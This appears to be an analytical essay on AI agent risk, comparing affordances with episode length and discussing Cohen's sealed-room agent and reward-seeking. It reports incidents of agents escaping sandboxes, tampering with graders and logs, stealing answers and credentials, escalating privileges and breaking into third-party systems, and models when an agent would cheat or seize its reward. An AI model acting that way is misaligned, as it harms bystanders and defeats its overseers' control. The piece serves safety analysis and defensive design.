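In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Carlsmith's section on episodes suggests a related idea that takes in space as well as time. It starts from everything that lies on a causal path from one of the agent's actions to its reward:

A ⇢ X ⇢ R

Here A is an action, R is the reward, and X is anything the action influences that in turn influences the reward. The arrows can stand for several steps. The commenter describes an episode as roughly the convex hull of all these Xs. A convex hull is the smallest region without gaps or dents that contains a set of points, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins.

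The region extends across machines and people as well as time. When the coding agent edits a file, a test program reads the file, a grading program counts the passing tests and a disk stores the count. All of these lie on a path to the reward, so they fall within the region. If a person also reviews the code on Friday, the region includes the reviewer and the days before the review, even if the agent worked for only four minutes on Monday.

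In this picture, a reward-seeker cares about the effects that lead to its reward and ignores the rest. Deleting the table of orders makes the program faster, which leads to the reward, so the agent has a reason to control those steps. The deletion also leaves the company unable to answer customers who ask for refunds, but the agent has no reason to attend to that because it doesn't affect the reward.

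New tools or permissions can enlarge the part of the world through which an agent can affect its reward, even if the number of actions stays the same. If the agent can email the reviewer, it can affect its reward through those emails or through any colleague whose opinion the reviewer trusts. Two agents with ten actions each can therefore have episodes that cover very different amounts of the world.

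The suggestion is only a few lines long and leaves open whether to count every path that exists or only those the agent could find and use. Counting every path would make most episodes enormous, since almost anyone might influence the reviewer somehow. For judging risk, it is more useful to count the paths the agent could exploit with the actions it has.

### The agent in the sealed room

Cohen and colleagues design an agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), for which this region stops at the walls of a room. BoMAI is a mathematical construction that nobody could run, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternative versions of it.

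The agent's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent displays some text, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it, and the door then locks again.

The seal has to stop every kind of signal. Cohen and colleagues describe a glass chamber inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum between the layers and a metal cage to block radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator inside. They consider this risk to the operator much smaller than the risk a coal miner faces.

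The safety argument starts from an agent that chooses its actions only to increase reward in the current episode. The agent cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the operator has given all the rewards for that episode. Power in the outside world is therefore useless to the agent, even if it knows exactly how to get it.

However, the agent must also believe this. Because the reward is stored in a computer's memory, the agent might suspect that its reward is whatever number is eventually stored there, regardless of what the operator entered. It would then have a motive to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that changes the number. If nobody has ever altered the memory, the agent's experience fits this suspicion as well as it fits the truth.

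Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the initial weights that the agent gives to its many models of the world. The agent plans each episode with whichever model is then most probable. A model's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs to compute what happens during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten more units of memory than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight, other things being equal. A model that tracks how the outside world responds to the agent during the episode should need more memory than one in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens, so the penalty favours the second.

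They call a model benign if the reward in it doesn't depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in the same episode have caused. Besides a room that doesn't leak, the proof needs three assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models that the agent considers.
- Any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

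The result is that, as β approaches 0,

P(from some episode onwards, the agent plans only with benign models) → 1

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, who chooses the agent's actions in some episodes while it learns. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on making the agent useless.

The theorem puts no time limit on "eventually", so a disaster in the tenth episode would be consistent with it. Cohen and colleagues give only an informal reply to this problem. They expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

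They acknowledge that the evidence for the assumption about memory is limited. They compared ten successful learning programs on simple control problems and found that larger problems tended to need larger networks, with the widest layer ranging from 8 to 1,600 units. But two walking tasks described by the same number of variables needed 400 and 1,600 units, and the results are weak evidence about models of the whole world.

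### Removing the seal or the motive

Suppose the room has an internet connection but the agent still cares only about the current episode. It can now affect the outside world and benefit from doing so before the episode ends. For example, it could pay someone to threaten the operator's family, or break into another system that controls the computer where the reward is stored. Limiting the episode to a few steps might stop it from succeeding, but that is a weaker kind of safety, because the agent would still have a use for outside power and might only fail to get it. The original argument was meant to hold even for an all-knowing agent, since outside power would be useless to an agent in a sealed room.

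Now suppose the seal is intact but the agent cares about its reward in all future episodes. Nothing escapes while the door is shut, but the operator eventually walks out remembering what the agent wrote. The agent could persuade the operator to build a device that guarantees it full reward from the next episode onwards. Cohen and colleagues' causal diagram includes this route from the room to the outside world and back between episodes. The route is harmless in their original design because the agent doesn't care about the next episode. They expect AIXI, an earlier theoretical agent of Hutter's whose motive has no such limit, to eventually seek power over the world so that it can control its own reward.

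The seal therefore prevents the outside world from affecting reward in the current episode, and the episodic motive means the agent doesn't care about reward in later episodes. The argument depends on both, and on the rule that opening the door ends the episode. If the operator could leave and return partway through, the agent could use the operator to arrange something outside that raised its reward later in the same episode.

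Cohen and colleagues set a time limit only to ensure that every episode ends. Apart from the operator's need for food and air, their argument would work as well for a month-long episode as for a minute-long one. Length matters somewhat for building the room, because a longer episode gives the operator more time and energy to get a signal through the walls. But with an internet connection, the argument fails whatever the episode's length. This supports the view that affordances matter more than the number of actions, although it also shows how much depends on the agent's motive, which is not an affordance.

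Even with both protections in place, the agent's answers begin to have effects when the operator leaves. The agent has an incentive to give answers that look correct to the operator, even if they are not. An operator who takes away a persuasive but faulty bridge design may build the bridge. Cohen and colleagues regard such mistakes as recoverable. After finding a fault, a better-informed team could return with a new proposal, ask the agent for the best argument against it, and so become better judges of the agent's work. Their answer is reasonable if the team finds the fault before the bridge is built, but less reassuring if people are already using it.

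They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. Once it had the reward, it would have no reason to cancel the threat, because it doesn't care what happens outside. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, so the operator could prevent the damage by doing nothing there. This would work, but an operator who couldn't tell which piece of advice was dangerous would have to discard everything learned in the episode. They add that worldwide catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat the agent could make.

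### A reward that is never final

BoMAI's designers worried that the agent might care about a number in the computer's memory after the episode had ended. Carlsmith describes a model that does care about its score after the episode. It wants nobody ever to edit that score, so it has a reason to keep power indefinitely.

Suppose the model earned a score of 0.9 for a five-action bug fix, and a program recorded it at noon. If the model cares about the number that the training algorithm uses, nothing that happens after the algorithm updates the weights can affect what it wants. But if it cares about the recorded number staying at 0.9, later events still matter, since an engineer could correct the entry next week or the company could delete the database in ten years. On the causal-path view, everything that could ever change the entry then lies on a path to what the model wants, so the region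 has no end in time.

Carlsmith considers such a model close to a reward-seeker, but not one in the strict sense. A developer might not notice the difference, because both models would fix the bug in the same way and for nearly the same reason. Carlsmith therefore advises caution about changing the rewards for old episodes.

That advice has a drawback, because changing old rewards is one way to make an agent care about its effects. If the developer can lower the agent's score after discovering a month later that it leaked a password, and trains on the lower score, the agent has a reason not to leak it. The agent would also have a reason to hide the leak for that month. A fixed date after which no score can change would at least limit how long the agent had that motive, provided it believed the date would hold.

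An agent's motives can also extend beyond an episode without anyone editing anything. Carlsmith imagines a supervisor who is very good at predicting how many gold coins an action will eventually produce, and who gives the reward immediately based on that prediction. Training then favours a model that plans for the coins, even though they arrive long after the weights have been adjusted. Carlsmith chooses not to count this longer span as part of the episode, but warns that this kind of training is one way to create agents with distant goals from short episodes.

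A commenter on the forum LessWrong takes this point further by imagining developers with excellent tools for reading a model's internal workings, who reward the model whenever they find signs that it cares about what will happen after the episode. Every reward would arrive within the episode, but training would aim to produce concern for what came later. The commenter concludes that the definition of an episode can determine which events influence training without determining which goals training encourages.

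## The argument that affordances set the limit

Affordances and episode length are easier to compare if both go into one quantity. Let V(A, H) be the highest expected harm of any plan that a particular AI system could carry out if it started with affordances A and took at most H actions. For example, a plan with a one in ten chance of causing $1 million of damage has an expected harm of $100,000. Harm that occurs after the agent stops counts in full, so V includes the harm from the missing order records and from the password that a thief uses a month later.

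V measures what an agent could do, but a reward-seeker would choose the most harmful plan only if that plan also earned it the most reward. V also depends on the system's skill, so a fair comparison of affordances with duration has to hold skill fixed.

Harm has to be measured in some unit, and money is good enough to show how V behaves, though it misses much of what matters about a leaked medical record. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues compared 12 published scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. They used economic loss to estimate how severe and how lasting the harm would be, with figures from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and acknowledged that it may be an imperfect proxy.

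The argument then has five premises:

1. Giving an agent more affordances never lowers V.
2. Allowing it more actions never lowers V, as long as it may do nothing.
3. With affordances fixed, V approaches a ceiling as the number of actions grows. Affordances fix the ceiling, and duration decides how much of it the agent can reach.
4. Many agents can get close to their ceiling in a few actions.
5. Across the agents that people actually use, differences in affordances change V more than differences in duration do.

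If all five premises are true, what an agent can do depends mainly on its affordances. No single source defends the whole argument. Sharkey and colleagues hold something close to the first premise, and recent work on computer security supports the third and fourth. The fifth has the least support, although the word "mainly" in the conclusion depends on it.

### More access and more time

The first premise follows from the definition. If A′ contains everything in A and something more, then

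V(A, H) ≤ V(A′, H)

because an agent with A′ can ignore the extra affordances and carry out any plan that A allowed. Sharkey and colleagues likewise note that a system's potential harm can rise with its affordances. The rise may be zero, since a second calculator adds nothing to the first. The premise, like Spera's model, leaves out changes to the controls around the agent.

The second premise has the same form:

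V(A, H) ≤ V(A, H + 1)

An agent allowed H + 1 actions can do at least as much harm as one allowed H, because it can take the same H actions and then stop. This assumes that the agent is free to do nothing. If it had to keep acting, the extra action might set off an alarm in time for someone to cancel a payment it had made.

Both inequalities point the same way, so affordances and duration both limit harm. An agent does no harm if it can take no actions, whatever it has access to, or if it has no affordances, however long it runs. Which of the two "mainly" limits harm therefore depends on whether V changes more as affordances vary or as duration varies, within realistic ranges for the agents people build.

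### The harm ceiling

Because V never falls as H increases, it must either level off or keep growing forever. The harm ceiling is the value it approaches:

C(A) = the limit of V(A, H) as H → ∞

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The payment tool accepts up to $2,000 per call and $10,000 per day. Suppose also that the worst the agent can do is pay the wrong people, and that the company never gets the money back. If H counts payment calls, then within one day

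V(A, H) = min($2,000 × H, $10,000)

The table compares this agent with one whose caps are both ten times higher. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Payment calls in the day | Greatest loss, original caps | Greatest loss, both caps × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 50 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The agent reaches its ceiling in five calls. Doubling the calls from five to ten doesn't increase the possible loss, while raising both caps tenfold multiplies the ceiling by ten. Below five calls, duration matters as much as the caps, since going from two calls to four doubles the possible loss from $4,000 to $8,000.

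The daily cap sets the maximum loss, and dividing it by the cap per call gives the number of calls needed to reach that maximum. If the company raised only the daily cap, to $100,000, the agent would need 50 calls to reach the new maximum, so a limit of ten calls would now prevent most of the loss. If the company raised only the cap per call, to $10,000, the maximum loss would stay the same, but the agent could cause it with a single call.

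The example also depends on the agent stopping at the end of the day. Over 30 days it could lose $300,000, and with no overall limit its losses would keep growing for as long as the company had money, so clock time would matter a great deal. The company could restore a ceiling by capping the whole assignment at, for example, $25,000.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, extends the idea of an overall limit from money to everything an agent can touch. The proposed system gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1 and gives the agent a total budget, which its actions use up. Software outside the model keeps the count. The agent's "blast radius", a security term for how far the damage from one failure can spread, is then

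permitted resources with a damage score ≤ total budget − budget already used

Suppose an agent has a budget of 0.8, has used 0.3, and hands part of its work to a helper agent. The first agent can touch only resources that score 0.5 or less. The helper gets no more permissions and no larger a budget than the first agent had, and it inherits the 0.3 already used, so it can't touch anything that the first agent couldn't. Muruaga proves that the blast radius never grows at such a handover. The proof depends on the helper inheriting the amount already used, because a helper that started from zero could use a resource scoring 0.7, which was beyond the first agent's remaining budget.

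The formula contains no limit on the number of actions, because extra actions can only use up more of the budget. It therefore closely resembles the harm ceiling, although it lists the resources within reach instead of adding up the damage. It also depends on accurate scores. If someone rates a customer database at 0.1 because nobody remembers what is in it, the agent will have plenty of budget to use it.

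An agent in a perfectly sealed sandbox can do no harm, even over 50,000 actions, if the developer then discards everything from the run and doesn't train on it. An agent in the sealed room that Cohen and colleagues designed could do more harm, because the operator leaves with its answers. The perfect seal is an assumption, though, and a longer episode gives an agent more chances to find the flaws in a real sandbox.

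A strict enough limit on affordances can rule out catastrophe, but a limit on duration can't unless it stops the agent from acting at all. An agent in direct control of nuclear weapons might need only one action to cause a catastrophe, and Stix and colleagues would reject such a deployment whatever its benefits. The argument for affordances depends on this difference, because one could equally define the ceiling by fixing the number of actions and letting the affordances grow. Duration would then set the ceiling, and affordances would determine how close the agent came to it, but the ceiling would be enormous even for a single action. The strictest limits on affordances make an agent useless for most work, though, so developers usually have to choose something in between.

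### Three patterns of harm

How quickly an agent approaches its ceiling depends on the kind of harm. Imagine three agents. The first can delete a database worth $1 million. The second can send messages that each do $5 of harm. The third could do $1 million of damage inside a company's network but needs at least 40 actions to break in. With these invented figures, V would be:

| Actions allowed | Deleting the database | Sending messages | Breaking into the network |
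|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $5 | $0 |
| 10 | $1,000,000 | $50 | $0 |
| 100 | $1,000,000 | $500 | $1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |

The claim that affordances matter most is strongest for harm done in one action, such as deleting a database. Once an agent can do that, letting it take more actions makes no difference to that harm. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, mentions agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake. Stein attributes these incidents to tools that allowed irreversible actions, and adds that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency can cause immediate and irreversible losses. An agent with the same faults and only reasoning tools could deceive its user, but it couldn't take any of these actions itself.

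*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as what one mistake or compromise can reach before the agent needs a new authorisation. The agent's credentials, network routes and tools determine its size. The paper also describes a review of one year of internal agent deployments, which found that broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences, while very narrow ones left agents reasoning from incomplete information.

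Some harms take two or three actions, and much the same applies to them. To leak a private file, for example, an agent has to read it and then send it. Muruaga's defence kept a record of the session and blocked forbidden combinations of this kind. To test it, he inserted the harmful tool call himself, straight after the agent's first legitimate one, so the experiment tested what an agent could do, not whether a model would misbehave. In AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and online tasks, data theft succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of cases without the defence and in none with it.

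Other harms were harder to stop. A further check compared each action with the user's declared task, and cut destructive attacks from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent and manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. The defences also lowered the agents' performance on legitimate work by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested. These results show that restricting access can prevent harm without shortening the task. They don't show how much a shorter task would have achieved, although a limit on actions could do little against an attack that comes on the second call.

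An agent may first need several actions to find the database or the file. A limit of three actions might therefore prevent even this kind of harm, but it would also prevent most useful work. The coding agent that fixed a bug in forty actions had ample time to search for either one.

### Harm that accumulates

The agent that sends messages is a counterexample to the general claim. If each message does harm d, and nothing limits the number of messages except the number of actions, then

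V(A, H) = d × H

Doubling the number of actions doubles the possible harm, as would doubling the harm per message. Neither affordances nor duration is the main limit, and V can keep growing until the agent runs out of people to write to.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano analyses a related situation in *Low-stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about a system's average behaviour over a long period. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the outcome, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developer can retrain the system on what it did. The damage it can do before retraining is then about

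ρ × k

If each message can do at most $5 of harm and the developer retrains after every 1,000 messages, the agent can do at most $5,000 of harm before it is retrained. The developer can halve that limit by restricting what the agent can do so that each message causes at most $2.50 of harm, or by retraining twice as often.

Christiano also considers continued retraining, where the goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that always behaved well, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Four times as many decisions would then allow only twice the total loss, halving the allowed average per decision. Such a bound is provable for a class of simple learning problems, and Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

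All of this requires people to recognise harmful decisions. If they can't, retraining won't correct the system, and Christiano warns that the situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which anyone understands. Small stakes per decision therefore don't guarantee safety over a long enough time.

Accumulating harm may depend on the delay k, which runs across episodes, rather than on the length of an episode. The agent discussed earlier sends 200,000 customer replies a year and gets a separate reward for each, so no episode lasts longer than one reply. If every reply does $5 of harm, the yearly total is still $1 million. The episodes are already as short as they can be, so the total depends on how many replies go out before somebody notices and steps in. The replies don't need to be part of a plan. Stein points out that many agents run on the same underlying model, so one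 fault can appear in all of them at once.

Changing an agent's affordances can also turn accumulating harm into one of the other patterns. A tool that sends the same message to 10,000 people lets the agent do $50,000 of harm in one action, while a quota of 100 messages caps the harm at $500. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which makes least privilege its first principle for agents, recommends rate limits to reveal attempts to gain extra privileges. Rate limits would also slow accumulating harm, but only a quota on the total would cap it.

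### Harm that needs a long chain of steps

Some harms require an agent to complete a long series of steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a test that simulates an attack on a company network. The agent must steal sensitive data from a protected database, which involves exploring the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing credentials, moving between machines and learning how unfamiliar software works. The attack has 32 steps, which the designers group into nine milestones, and a single attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes.

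If every step takes at least one action, an agent limited to 20 actions can't finish. It might do some damage along the way, but V for the theft itself is zero up to 31 actions and can jump after that. A limit on duration then determines whether the harm is possible, so the fourth premise is false for this pattern. Takeover is the extreme case, and the Redwood Research essay's argument that it needs enough actions in one episode concerns a very long chain.

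Access still matters here because it can reduce the number of steps the agent needs. An agent that starts with the database password and a connection to the machine that holds the data can skip exploring and stealing credentials, and may need only one query to copy the records. The same theft then fits the first pattern instead of the third. A limit of 20 actions therefore protects the database only if the agent's permissions don't already let it skip most of the steps.

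The harm an agent can do also depends on its skill. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a result the institute reported in April 2026. The institute has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards against cyberattacks disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Extra actions may not help a model that can't find a way in. Replacing it with a more skilled model can sharply increase V, even if the permissions and the limit on actions stay the same.

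A single agent can often do harm in all three ways. An email assistant might leak a file in two actions, mislead hundreds of people one message at a time, or use what it reads to gain access to other systems step by step. As the developer shortens its episodes, the long chains of actions become impossible first. The harm that accumulates within each episode shrinks in proportion. The leak remains possible until episodes are so short that the assistant can hardly do anything, so preventing it requires changing what the assistant can read or where it can send data.

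### How much affordances and duration vary in practice

The fifth premise is about the agents people use in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, about 60 times the median. In late September 2025, the figure was under 25 minutes. These are clock times, and a turn need not match an episode or contain a predictable number of actions.

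If harm accumulates with each action, sixty times as many actions would mean sixty times the harm. The invoice agent could do at most five times the harm of one payment, because it reaches its daily cap after five payments. For an agent that can delete the whole database at once, the extra actions would add no harm. Differences in affordances are harder to quantify, but their effect can easily be larger than sixtyfold. A payment tool with a $2 million limit has a thousand times the ceiling of one with a $2,000 limit, and an agent that can only read public web pages may be able to do almost no harm.

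Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual tool calls by agents that its customers had built. Claude, the company's own model, scored each call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. The two scores often diverged. Routine monitoring of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Autonomy here means acting without explicit instructions, which isn't the same as running for a long time. Still, the figures fit the view that an agent's independence is a poor guide to how much damage it could do.

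Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, but such actions aren't spread evenly. An agent can send an email only if it has a tool for doing so, and it can then send one on its first action. If every action instead had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, duration would matter more, since a run of 100 actions would include at least one irreversible action about 55 per cent of the time. The average is more useful for estimating how often accidents happen than for finding the worst that a particular agent could do.

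The range of affordances is also growing. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated their use from download counts. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change things, rather than read or analyse them, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of estimated use. Much of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Most action tools served work of medium importance, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing quickly. Download counts don't show whether an agent ever called a tool, or what permissions it had if it did.

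The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the likelihood and severity of losing control of an AI system depend heavily on where and how people deploy it. It lists permission to run code, make payments and open accounts among the important factors. This is good support for the view that affordances matter a great deal, but the report doesn't compare them with duration. A direct test of the fifth premise would vary permissions and the number of actions separately for the same agent and measure the harm it could do in each case.

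A developer can make a simpler comparison for one agent by dividing its harm ceiling by the worst harm it could do in a single action. The result is the largest factor by which extra actions could multiply the harm. It is 1 for the agent that can delete the database and 5 for the invoice agent over a day. For the agent with no limit on its messages, the factor has no fixed maximum, so the number of actions deserves as much attention as the permissions.

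## When harm raises reward within the episode

An agent that can do enormous damage may have no reason to do any. A reward-seeker chooses the plan that it expects to earn the most reward, and does whatever harm that plan involves. This is the chosen harm, D(A, H). It can't exceed V(A, H), the harm of the worst plan within the agent's reach, and it will often be far smaller because most harmful plans earn no reward. For example, deleting a company's customer records doesn't help an agent fix a bug in the company's website.

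Some harmful plans increase an agent's reward within the episode. The agent may gain reward by changing how its work is graded, taking answers or resources from elsewhere, removing an obstacle, or doing its task in a way that happens to damage something else.

### Four routes from reward to harm

To change its grading, an agent needs write access to the tests, the stored score or the machine that runs the grading program. If the grader is a person or another model, being able to send it a message may be enough. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes models that tried to erase or alter their own message logs, inject malicious code into the evaluator's container, and print text meant to mislead the automated grader. None of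 the attempts OpenAI saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. Tampering like this does more direct harm if other people's work runs on the same systems.

Taking answers from elsewhere requires a network connection, read access or a credential. During training, one of OpenAI's agents had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that let it write files into the hidden copy's environment, used this to reach the program, and copied it into its submission. The grader rewarded the submission, so training reinforced the theft. Most of the cheating that OpenAI found was milder, such as looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. An agent looking for answers does no harm by reading a public page, but it may do a lot by opening a private database.

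The agent may also take resources. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four security incidents describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address and, to register one, a phone number. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider.

An obstacle might be a permission check, a monitor or somebody else's program on a shared machine. Removing it takes administrator rights, or permission to delete or stop things. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post on a local social media site and make its "updated" time show a particular minute. The site offered no way to set the time, but the agent found that its browser had root privileges, meaning full control of the machine. It used them to give itself the same privileges, then changed the time. The result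 was harmless, but an agent that did this on a shared machine would also gain control over everyone else's work.

To do damage through indifference, an agent needs only a tool or permission with side effects. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example from tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan. An agent that had to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A developer can sometimes prevent such damage by making the careful option as quick as the careless one, but this wouldn't stop an agent from stealing an answer it needs.

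### Comparing honest and forbidden work

A simple rule predicts when a reward-seeker will break the rules. Let success earn a reward of 1 and failure 0. Let *p* be the chance that honest work succeeds, *q* the chance that a forbidden route succeeds if nobody stops it, and *c* the chance that somebody catches the agent before it gets the reward. An agent that gets nothing when caught prefers the forbidden route if

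q × (1 − c) > p

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and failing or being caught earns 0. If honest work succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and the forbidden route succeeds 90 per cent of the time but has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the expected reward is 0.40 for honest work and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the forbidden route, so the agent cheats. The calculation doesn't include harm to other people, so the forbidden route is worth 0.72 whether it costs a stranger nothing or $1 million.

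The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Honest work | Forbidden route | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.40 | 0.72 | Forbidden |
| 60% chance of being caught before the reward | 0.40 | 0.36 | Honest |
| Honest work succeeds 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.72 | Honest |
| Being caught costs 2 points within the episode | 0.40 | 0.32 | Honest |
| The task is impossible to do honestly | 0 | 0.72 | Forbidden |
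| 95% chance of being caught a week after the reward | 0.40 | 0.72 | Forbidden |

With the original success rates, monitors would have to catch the agent cheating more than 56 per cent of the time for honest work to earn more reward than cheating. If the task is impossible, only catching it every time or adding a penalty would remove the advantage of cheating.

An agent with enough actions can also try both routes. If it can tell that its honest attempt has failed, and the failure carries no penalty, it can then take the forbidden route, for a total of 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.72, or about 0.83. Such an agent would look honest for most of the episode. A shorter episode might force it to choose one route, and with these figures it would choose to cheat.

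The last row of the table shows why punishment after the reward doesn't deter this agent. The company might shut it down, delete it or retrain it, but only after the last thing the agent cares about has happened. As Redwood Research points out, the current episode is also a reward-seeker's only chance to get what it wants, so it gains nothing by waiting for a safer opportunity. A schemer cares about what happens after the episode, and Carlsmith suggests that it might avoid misbehaving until it is extremely confident of not getting caught. The threat of later discovery may therefore restrain a schemer more than it restrains a reward-seeker, even though the schemer is more dangerous.

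Punishment after the episode ends can still be useful because retraining may change how the next version behaves, although it may only teach that version to hide its cheating better. A developer who can revise the episode's score afterward would deter the agent, but only by lengthening the period over which it seeks reward.

### When more access means less harm

Giving an agent more affordances never lowers V, but it can lower the chosen harm. For example, an agent has to summarise sales figures that sit in a locked database. Working from public information, it has a 10 per cent chance of success, while breaking into the database is worth 0.72. It breaks in. If the developer gives it permission to read the figures, honest work succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the agent has no reason to attack anything. The worst it could do has grown, because it can now leak the figures easily, but what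 it chooses to do is almost harmless. If A′ is the larger set of affordances, both of these can be true:

V(A, H) ≤ V(A′, H)

D(A′, H) < D(A, H)

OpenAI's records fit this pattern. Its models were especially likely to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. On 8 May 2026, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using several linked files but had no internet connection. After reasoning for a long time, it tried to trick a package server, one of the few tools it could reach, into fetching outside material. If the agent had been able to open the linked files, it would have had no reason to attack the server.

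Impossible tasks had a similar effect. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the security test that the agents were taking in July. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, which they used to help one another cheat. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Hard tasks also keep agents working for longer, so the lack of an honest solution may not explain the whole difference.

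More access helps only if it makes honest work easier. On 13 May, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't find. Unlike the agent with the spreadsheet, it could reach the internet through a controlled connection. It searched public sources and didn't find the file, then tried to get it with somebody's Hugging Face access token, which was already exposed online. The connection made this forbidden attempt possible but didn't provide the file.

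An internet connection can thus raise both *p* and *q*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with real internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Those actions required the connection, but the figures don't show how the model would have behaved without it.

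It also helps to give agents permission to stop. In one of the four incidents Anthropic assessed in September, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after finding that it couldn't abort its task. Anthropic had not yet examined this case in depth. Still, a developer could give agents a way to report that a task is impossible, and reward correct reports. A reward of 0.75 would exceed the 0.72 from a forbidden route. Somebody would have to check the reports, because otherwise an agent with a 40 per cent chance of doing the task honestly would get more reward by falsely calling it impossible.

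People usually cite least privilege as a reason to remove permissions a task doesn't need. With a reward-seeker, a developer also has to check that the agent has every permission the task needs.

### Modest goals and the use of force

We have good reasons to expect restraint from a reward-seeker even when it has dangerous affordances. In Carlsmith's paperclip example, an agent with a small goal and a near deadline can get over 99 per cent of what it wants without seizing anything. Carlsmith also stresses that an agent only needs to behave well given the options it will actually have. A reward-seeker would take control of its reward if it could, but developers can avoid giving it the opportunity. This advice applies to early systems of roughly human ability, which developers might contain while using them for valuable research.

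Mallen adds in Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seeking that these agents are easy to satisfy. Reward is only a number, so a developer can easily give an agent nearly all the reward it wants as long as it doesn't appear to behave dangerously. Mallen calls this satiation. If cooperation guarantees a reward of 0.95, the agent has no incentive to take a forbidden route worth 0.72.

Satiation has several drawbacks. An agent that gets its reward whatever the quality of its work may stop working hard. Mallen hopes that a model which also wants to help would then concentrate on helping, but he calls the idea speculative and warns that it could strengthen any more ambitious motives the model has. The agent also has to believe the offer, and may not if developers have lied to it before. Others could also make the same offer. A more ambitious AI system could promise reward to a reward-seeker in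 return for help against the developers, and the promise would be credible if that system looked capable of taking over.

Mallen doesn't think modest goals will keep highly capable systems safe. People may misjudge good work, change the rules or switch the agent off before it receives its reward, so a sufficiently capable agent with enough affordances might find it more reliable to take control of the reward and prevent anyone from interfering. He calls this danger "outcome enforcement".

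Under the decision rule, even a small advantage could lead the agent to choose force. If cooperation brings the reward with probability 0.97 and force with probability 0.99, the agent chooses force, because it gives no weight to what other people lose. A modest goal limits how much reward the agent wants, but not how certain it wants to be of getting it. An agent whose attempt at force would almost certainly fail does much better by cooperating.

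Carlsmith and Mallen therefore disagree less than they seem to, because Carlsmith's reassurance is mainly about systems for which using force is not worth the risk, while Mallen is warning about systems for which it has become worth it. Mallen somewhat doubts that a desire for reward on one episode would directly motivate an AI to take over the world, and he thinks systems capable of doing so may by then have more ambitious motives. Episode length still matters, because force has to succeed before the episode ends. But an agent that already administers the computers holding its reward needs far fewer actions than one that must first break into them.

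### Honest tests

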